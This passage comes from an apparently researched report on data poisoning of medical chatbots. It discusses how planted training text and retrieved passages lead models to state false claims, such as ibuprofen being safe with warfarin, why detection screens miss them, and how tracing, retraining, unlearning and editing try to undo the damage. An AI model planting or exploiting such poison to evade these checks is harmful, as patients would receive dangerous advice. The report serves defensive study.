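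GPT-4 turns each medical statement in the answer into a triplet of two concepts and a relationship, such as "aspirin, does not treat, hemorrhagic stroke". MedCPT converts the parts into embeddings and finds the closest entries in the graph, so that "lung cancer" can match "lung carcinoma". If there is an exact match, the screen discards the looser ones. It then counts the statement as true if the graph contains the complete triplet, and as false otherwise. For a negative statement, the screen reverses the result. For example, "aspirin does not treat hemorrhagic stroke" counts as true because the graph has no entry that aspirin may treat it. A whole passage presumably fails if any of its statements counts as false.

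The screen therefore treats a gap in the graph as evidence. It would reject a true statement about a new drug that the graph doesn't cover yet. More dangerously, it could accept a false reassurance, such as the statement that ibuprofen doesn't interact with warfarin. The screen correctly rejects that statement if the graph records the interaction, but if the entry is missing, it finds no interaction and passes the statement as true. The screen would probably also miss wrong doses, because a graph that links concepts may contain no numbers to check them against.

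On whole passages, the screen had a recall of 91.9%, a precision of 80.3% and an F1 of 85.7%. In a test on 100,000 triplets taken or rearranged from the graph, the lookup alone classified 99.4% correctly. Most of the errors on real passages must therefore come from extracting the triplets or from facts that the graph lacks.

The precision figure depends heavily on how many of the test passages were harmful. Alber and colleagues also report an accuracy of 78.1%, which makes it possible to work this out. For every 100 harmful passages:

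Caught: 91.9, so missed: 8.1

Flagged in total: 91.9 ÷ 0.803 = 114.4, so false alarms: 22.5

All errors: 8.1 + 22.5 = 30.6, which is 21.9% of all passages

All passages: 30.6 ÷ 0.219 = 140, so harmless ones: 40

About 71% of the test passages were harmful, and the screen wrongly flagged about 56% of the harmless ones. Results for a version labelled "manual", in which people presumably extracted the triplets, imply a false-positive rate of about 22%. They also imply that only half the passages were harmful, so the two versions may not have been tested on the same passages, and both rates are rough.

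In ordinary use, far fewer than 71% of answers should be harmful. The table assumes 91.9% recall throughout and applies both false-positive rates to 10,000 answers.

| Harmful answers in 10,000 | Caught | False alarms at 56% | Flagged answers that are harmful, at 56% | The same, at 22% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,100 (roughly as in the test) | 6,525 | 1,624 | 80% | 91% |
| 700 | 643 | 5,208 | 11% | 24% |
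| 100 | 92 | 5,544 | 1.6% | 4.0% |
| 10 | 9 | 5,594 | 0.2% | 0.4% |

The 7% in the second row is close to the harm rate Kowatek reports for the lowest vaccine dose. Even at that rate, about eight of every nine flagged answers would be harmless at the higher false-positive rate. A hospital that blocked every flagged answer would lose more than half of its harmless answers, and one that sent the flagged answers to a doctor would take up a great deal of the doctor's time. The screen could still be useful for a small set of high-risk subjects, such as drug interactions, if someone made sure the graph covered them properly.

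### Telling poisoning from ordinary errors

A defender who finds a harmful answer doesn't know whether someone planted it, because chatbots make many mistakes without an attacker. In the *BMJ Open* audit, two experts rated 49.6% of the answers as problematic, including 19.6% as highly problematic. The percentages fit a total of 250 answers, with five chatbots each answering ten questions on each of five subjects. Tiller and colleagues chose subjects prone to misinformation, so the rates would be lower for everyday questions. The rates may also be quite different for the chatbots of October 2026.

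The audit still shows why a high error rate makes poisoning difficult to notice. Suppose an attack raised the rate of highly problematic answers by 4.8 percentage points, the probable effect of the lowest Alber dose, from 19.6% to 24.4%. A tester with a clean twin, meaning a model trained in the same way without the planted text, could compare the two. The number of answers needed from each model for a gap of this size to reach the usual threshold of statistical significance is

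n = 1.96² × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. This gives about 570 answers from each model. For a rise from 2.4% to 7.2%, which is the same number of points, it gives about 150. A higher ordinary error rate makes the test more laborious, but a patient tester could still do it.

Without a clean twin to compare against, a tester could collect any number of answers, measure the 24.4% precisely, and still not know that it would have been 19.6% without the poisoning. Exam scores can't settle whether a model is poisoned either, because poisoned models can score about as well as clean ones.

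Other chatbots are poor substitutes for a twin. HealthDay reports that the five chatbots gave answers of similar quality, although Grok gave more highly problematic ones than chance would predict. Differences in training or tuning could easily explain that, so it is not evidence of poisoning. Quality also varied a good deal by subject, with the best answers on vaccines and cancer and the worst on nutrition and athletic performance. If poisoning had lowered the quality of a chatbot's vaccine answers to that of its nutrition answers, they would not have looked unusual for the time.

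A hospital can check individual claims by asking the model a fixed list of questions with settled answers, such as whether ibuprofen is safe with warfarin. A wrong answer needs correcting, whatever caused it. But the list can only reveal falsehoods about the topics it covers, and an attacker could choose from thousands of drugs.

A defender can build a clean version of a retrieval system for comparison without retraining the model. Dahal and Xiong had the same model answer each question with and without the planted passages and kept everything else the same. Unlike them, a hospital wouldn't know which passages were planted, but it could run the same questions against a smaller collection that its staff had checked by hand and review the answers that differ. Building a clean version of a trained model requires another training run on clean text, and the developer would first have to know which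 text to leave out.

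## How the damage is undone

When a hospital's chatbot wrongly tells a patient that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, the staff first need to know whether the claim came from a retrieved passage or from the model's weights. In *Who Taught the Lie?*, Zhang, Xin and colleagues (2025; not the Zhang group that studied pretraining attacks) suggest asking the model the same question without any retrieved text. If it still gives the wrong answer, the fault is probably in the model, whether or not an attacker put it there. They tested this on wrong answers from unattacked systems, 100 per question set, and correctly traced 97% of them to the model.

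They don't report how often the test attributes misinformation to the model when a planted passage was at fault. This would happen if an attacker had tampered with both the training data and the retrieved documents, and staff who looked no further would leave the false passages in place.

### Tracing an answer to its passages

Repairing a retrieval system means tracing the wrong answer to the passages that caused it, deleting them, rebuilding the index and asking the question again. Zhang and colleagues built RAGOrigin to do the tracing. It needs the question, the wrong answer and access to the document collection, but not access to the inner workings of the retriever or the model.

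RAGOrigin ranks the whole collection by similarity to the question and works down the list in groups the size of a normal retrieval, usually five passages. It gives each group to the model and checks whether the wrong answer reappears, stopping once half of the groups tested have failed to reproduce it. Suppose an attacker planted nine passages about ibuprofen and warfarin, which rank as the top nine. The first two groups reproduce the false claim and the next two don't, so the tool stops with 20 suspects.

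It then gives each suspect a score:

score = (similarity to the question + fit with the question + fit with the wrong answer) ÷ 3

One "fit" term measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the passage, and the other measures how well it can predict the wrong answer. The tool puts all three terms on a common scale before averaging them. A standard clustering method then splits the suspect passages into a high-scoring and a low-scoring group, and the tool labels the high-scoring group as planted.

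The main tests used five collections of general-knowledge questions and nine attacks, with five planted passages per question. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded before and after the researchers deleted the passages each tool flagged. RAGForensics is an older tool that uses a language model to judge which passages are planted.

| Aim of the attack | Before deletion | After RAGForensics | After RAGOrigin |
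|---|---|---|---|
| A chosen wrong answer (five attacks) | 69–100% | 0–5% | 0–1% |
| A refusal to answer (four attacks) | 69–100% | 55–97% | 0% |

RAGOrigin does much better than the older tool on attacks that make a system refuse to answer. On planted falsehoods, which matter more here, the older tool did almost as well. Tracing a wrong answer took RAGOrigin about two seconds on a machine with eight graphics processors and cost at most 0.04 cents in model fees. In a combined collection of 16.7 million texts, it missed no more than 1% of the planted ones.

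### When deletion is incomplete

RAGOrigin searches further down the ranking than the passages behind the wrong answer, because other planted passages may sit just below them. Suppose the top nine passages are all planted and the system retrieves five. If the hospital deletes only those five, the other four move up and the patient gets the same wrong answer again.

Zhang and colleagues tested a version that looked only at the top five passages. It missed 48% of the passages planted by the basic attack from the PoisonedRAG study. Its overall accuracy was 52%, exactly what remains after a 48% miss rate, so nearly all the passages it examined must have been planted. The clustering step always makes two groups, and when there were no genuine passages to put in the second, it had to label some planted ones as genuine. Lower-ranked passages don't seem to explain the misses.

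Even a low miss rate adds up when there are many planted passages. If a tool misses each one with probability m, independently of the others, the chance that it finds all n is

P(all found) = (1 − m)ⁿ

If tracing misses 1% of planted passages, the chance of finding all five is 95%. RAGOrigin missed up to 3% in a test with between 5 and 50 planted passages per question. At that rate, the chance of finding all 50 would be only 22%. One leftover passage can still matter, since a single planted passage among five changed about half of the answers in the PoisonedRAG experiments. The hospital can trace again if the wrong answer returns, so a missed passage may not last long if someone keeps asking the question.

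Because the tool always splits the suspects into two groups, it also labels some of them as planted when none are. An attacker could exploit this by reporting a correct answer as wrong. For example, a false complaint about the warfarin warning might lead the hospital to delete the guidance behind it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and recommend that a person check before anything is removed.

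The tests also used passages written to answer particular questions. A misleading case report about a patient who took both drugs without harm might not closely match either the question or the wrong answer. An outdated guideline might match both, even though nobody planted it. The hospital would still want to remove the guideline, but would be wrong to conclude that someone had attacked the system.

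### Cutting out a single sentence

Deleting a whole passage can destroy useful information. A discharge note, for example, may contain one false recommendation among twenty correct statements about a patient. *Needle-in-RAG* describes a tool, RAGCharacter, that tries to find the exact words responsible.

During normal use, the system records the passages it gives the model and their positions in the input. When someone reports a wrong answer, RAGCharacter looks for that answer in the recorded passages, hides the matching words and runs the model again. If the wrong answer persists, it hides up to five whole passages, one at a time, to see which most affects the answer. It then hides up to five sentences within that passage and, if necessary, up to 12 shorter phrases. Finally, it repeatedly halves the best candidate to find the shortest piece of text whose removal changes the answer.

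The researchers scored the tool with F1, this time counting characters rather than whole texts. Across five attacks, average scores ranged from 0.86 to 0.98 on Natural Questions and from 0.69 to 0.96 on MS MARCO, a noisier collection. Existing tools scored below 0.15 on Natural Questions, but the comparison is hardly fair because they flag entire passages, and the false claim is only a small part of each one. After the researchers adapted three of these tools to pick out short stretches of text, the tools scored between 0.31 and 0.82 on Natural Questions.

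RAGCharacter was least accurate when the planted text didn't state the false claim in obvious words. On the hardest attack, 23% of the characters it marked on MS MARCO were false positives. The tool relies partly on finding the wrong answer word for word in a passage, which suits questions with short factual answers, but a chatbot's three-paragraph answer about blood thinners may repeat none of the planted wording. The tool also assumes that the harm comes from one or a few continuous stretches of text, whereas a medical report can mislead through what it emphasises throughout.

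RAGCharacter examines only the passages the model received for one question and doesn't look for copies elsewhere in the collection. The researchers also didn't test rerunning the search after the edit. Removing a sentence changes the passage's embedding and may change where the software divides the document, so the next search could return different passages, including planted ones that had ranked lower.

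A hospital should rebuild the index and then test the chatbot by asking about the two drugs in several ways, including by brand name. If the false page is on the open web, the hospital can only block it from its own system. The page remains available to other chatbots until its owner or the search provider removes it.

### Retraining without the planted text

A false claim in a model's weights can't be deleted like a passage in a document. The most thorough repair is to remove the planted text from the training data and train a new model from scratch. When a developer has to remove one person's private records, researchers judge quicker methods against retraining, because the developer knows exactly which records to leave out. With poisoning, Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that any planted text the developer failed to identify goes into the new model.

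*Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) gives a measure of how complete the developer's list is:

γ = planted items identified ÷ all planted items

If an attacker planted 2,000 articles and the developer found 1,500 of them, γ, the fraction found, is 0.75 and 500 articles remain. Whether those 500 would teach the new model the false claim depends on how much text that takes. In the backdoor study by Souly and colleagues, 250 planted documents were enough and 100 were not, so finding 150 of the 250 and retraining without them would probably have removed the backdoor, since only 100 would remain. Retraining can therefore work with an incomplete list of planted documents, while deletion from a retrieval system often fails with one, though nobody knows how many documents it takes to teach a model a false medical claim.

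Making the list is the hard part. One approach uses influence functions, which estimate how much a model's answer would change if the developer left out a particular training example. In its basic form, the estimate is

influence ≈ gₐᵀ H⁻¹ g_d

Here g_d is the direction in which the training document pushes the weights, gₐ is the direction that would make the wrong answer more likely, and H describes how sharply the training error curves around the current weights. A document scores highly if it pushes the model towards the wrong answer. For a model with billions of weights, H is too large to calculate in full, so researchers approximate it.

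*Delta-Influence* (2024) applies influence functions to poisoned image data. Researchers do not seem to have run a comparable test that traces a planted medical claim back through a language model's pretraining corpus. This would be difficult because thousands of articles may each contribute a little to the same answer.

A developer who already knows the false claim can take a cruder approach and delete every document in the corpus that mentions both ibuprofen and warfarin, then add reliable text about the combination. The developer wouldn't need to sort the planted documents from the genuine ones, because deleting both would lose very little in a corpus of trillions of tokens. This works only for a specific claim, and only for someone who has the corpus and can afford the training run, which rules out nearly every hospital. It would do little about harm that spreads to other subjects, as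 happened in the Alber study.

### Unlearning and editing

Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of chosen training data from a finished model without retraining it from scratch. Most of the direct evidence on using it against poisoning comes from image classifiers. *MUBox* (2025) tested several methods on a small classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images, after mislabelling some of the training images. One method preserved the model's ordinary accuracy when unlearning 2,500 images but not when unlearning 5,000. Results also varied with the type of attack, even though the researchers assumed that the model's owner already knew which images were poisoned.

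Few defenders would have such a complete list. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning*, summarising earlier tests, reports that existing methods get rapidly worse when γ falls below 0.8. Schoepf and Foster designed their method for incomplete lists. Unlearning with it reduced accuracy by an average of 1.41%, compared with 5.68% for an earlier method. This result concerns poison triggers, however, and removing a learned reaction to a trigger may be easier than removing a belief connected to much else a model has learned about a drug.

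False claims are also hard to remove because people can state the same claim in many ways. *LLM Unlearning Should Be Form-Independent* (2025) finds that unlearning often works on the wording used in the process but fails on others. For example, a model trained to stop completing the sentence "Ibuprofen is safe with warfarin" might still repeat the claim when a patient asks whether Advil is all right with a blood thinner.

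Teaching a model the truth doesn't necessarily remove the falsehood either. *OFFSIDE* (2025) applied five unlearning methods to misinformation in models that process images and text, then taught the models the correct facts. Without unlearning, one 7-billion-parameter model scored 8.36 on a measure of how well it still reproduced the misinformation. Four of the methods left that score between 7.87 and 8.49, and only one lowered it substantially, to 4.55. The model learned the correct facts about equally well in every case, scoring 9.19 to 9.26, so a test that checked only for correct answers would have missed the remaining misinformation.

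Another approach leaves the weights unchanged and corrects the model's answer before the user sees it. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) describes a system in which the model writes a draft and a search finds related entries in a list of things the model is supposed to have forgotten. A second model, the corrector, rewrites the draft if it reveals any of them. The researchers trained the corrector on questions about invented authors and school science, so its performance on medical claims is unknown. A hospital could in principle use a list of known falsehoods this way, but the list would protect patients only from claims someone had already discovered, and only when the search found the right entry.

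Editing a single fact can also leave related errors in place. The rank-one update that Han and colleagues used to insert false associations could restore a correct one, such as the maximum dose of acetaminophen. But Slocum and colleagues found that a newer editing method often changed one statement without changing its consequences. After such a repair, a model might give the right maximum dose when asked for it and still approve a schedule that exceeds it. Editing is probably most useful for temporarily correcting a dangerous number while the developer prepares a new model.

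### The repair trials on poisoned medical models

Alber and colleagues tested three repairs that require fewer resources on their poisoned models. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* describes these repairs in its supplement.

| Repair | Share of training text planted | What the team did |
|---|---|---|
| Cautionary prompt | 0.001% | Added a sentence asking for evidence-based and harmless responses |
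| Retrieval | 0.001% | Added the closest of 23,474,386 PubMed abstracts |
| Fine-tuning | 0.1% | Trained the model ten times over on 16,407 medical questions and answers |

All three trials used models with 4 billion parameters. The team had the models complete sentence openings and judged the results as before. None of the repairs significantly lowered the rate of harmful passages, but this doesn't rule out fixing a poisoned model with prompts, retrieval or fine-tuning.

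One reason for caution is the number of passages. For the retrieval trial, the supplement mentions 30 openings in one place and 20 completions in another, and it gives no harm rates for any of the repairs. The test the team used compares two rates like this:

z = (p₁ − p₂) ÷ √(2p̄(1 − p̄) ÷ n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the harm rates without and with the repair, p̄ is their average and n is the number of passages in each group. A repair counts as significant at the usual 5% level if z is above 1.645. Suppose the poisoned model's harm rate was 7% and the experts read 30 passages from each version. If retrieval had eliminated the harm completely, then

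z = 0.07 ÷ √(2 × 0.035 × 0.965 ÷ 30) = 1.48

A perfect repair would have failed the test. The next table gives the number of passages at which various improvements would just reach significance.

| Harm rate after repair, from 7% before | Passages needed from each version |
|---|---|
| 0% | 38 |
| 3.5% | 220 |
| 5.25% | About 1,020 |

The experts may have read more than 30 passages per repair, since the team could generate several from each opening. But even a few hundred would be too few to detect a modest improvement reliably, so the trials don't show whether a repair is useless or moderately helpful.

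The models were also base models, which made them badly suited to two of the repairs. A base model continues the text it is given, so it is unlikely to follow a request for harmless medical advice, or to treat an abstract placed before the words "vaccine dangers" as more than earlier text. Alber and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They add that further training with human or AI feedback has not eliminated invented answers in other studies, but a repair can be useful even if some errors remain.

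Another weakness of the retrieval trial was that the system added a single abstract to each opening, and only nine different abstracts came up in total. The search chose them for their similarity to a few words, such as a vaccine's name and "risks". The supplement doesn't show that these abstracts contradicted the planted claims. An accurate paper about a vaccine's side effects could even have led a model to write more about side effects.

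The fine-tuning trial faced a much larger dose of poison than the other two. At 0.1%, the planted text came to about 105 million tokens. If the question-and-answer pairs averaged as much as 500 tokens each, ten passes over them would amount to

16,407 × 500 × 10 ≈ 82 million tokens

So the model would still have processed less corrective text than false text, and the corrective text covered medicine in general. Slocum and colleagues typically needed thousands of examples to change a single claim. A general medical collection is unlikely to contain that many on any one vaccine, let alone on the particular falsehoods in the planted articles. The model was also tuned on questions but tested on unfinished sentences, so it might have improved at answering questions without the test showing it.

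The trials show that a developer can't assume a small amount of good medical text will fix a poisoned base model. They leave open whether several thousand accurate documents about the planted claim would correct a modern chatbot. Testing this would be fairly cheap, because the developer could plant a harmless falsehood in an existing open model instead of pretraining a new one.

### Clean retrieval over a poisoned model

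Retrieval may work better with a chatbot than it did in the Alber trial. A model that relies on retrieved text as heavily as those in the PoisonedRAG experiments did should often follow a correct passage too, even if it learned the false claim in training. No study appears to have tested this on an instruction-tuned model with a planted medical falsehood.

How well it would work depends on how often the system finds a passage that addresses the claim. If r is that share of questions, the overall rate of harmful answers is

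harm = r × (harm with the right passage) + (1 − r) × (harm without it)

Suppose a poisoned model says ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin in 60% of its answers when it receives no warning, and in 10% when it receives a clear one. These rates are invented for the example.

| Questions for which the warning comes up | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| 95% | 12.5% |
| 50% | 35% |
| 0% | 60% |

The middle row could apply to patients who misspell a drug's name or use a brand name that the retriever handles poorly. A passage about the right drug isn't enough. With five accurate passages on how warfarin works, or on which vegetables to avoid while taking it, the model would still have to answer the question about ibuprofen from its weights.

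When the corpus has nothing relevant, a basic retriever still returns the closest passages it has, however distant. The model may then state the planted claim in an answer with respectable references. This could be worse than an answer without sources, since a patient or a busy doctor may take the references as confirmation.

A hospital could set a minimum similarity score and have the system return a "no reliable source found" message when no passage reaches that score. The minimum is hard to choose because genuine textbook passages can score as little as 15% of what a near-perfect match would. A strict cut-off would therefore block many good answers along with the unsupported ones.

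The hospital could also use a model that readily declines to answer. In the *Needle-in-RAG* experiments, GPT-5 mini declined in 88% to 97% of cases when attackers had planted passages, while some open models almost never declined. Those tests used false passages rather than irrelevant ones, so they don't show what GPT-5 mini would do when retrieval finds nothing useful. A chatbot that declined nine out of ten questions would also be of little use to patients.

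Even when retrieval works well, the falsehood stays in the weights. It can return if someone uses the same model without retrieval, for example to draft a letter to a patient, or if the hospital removes the passage that contradicts it.
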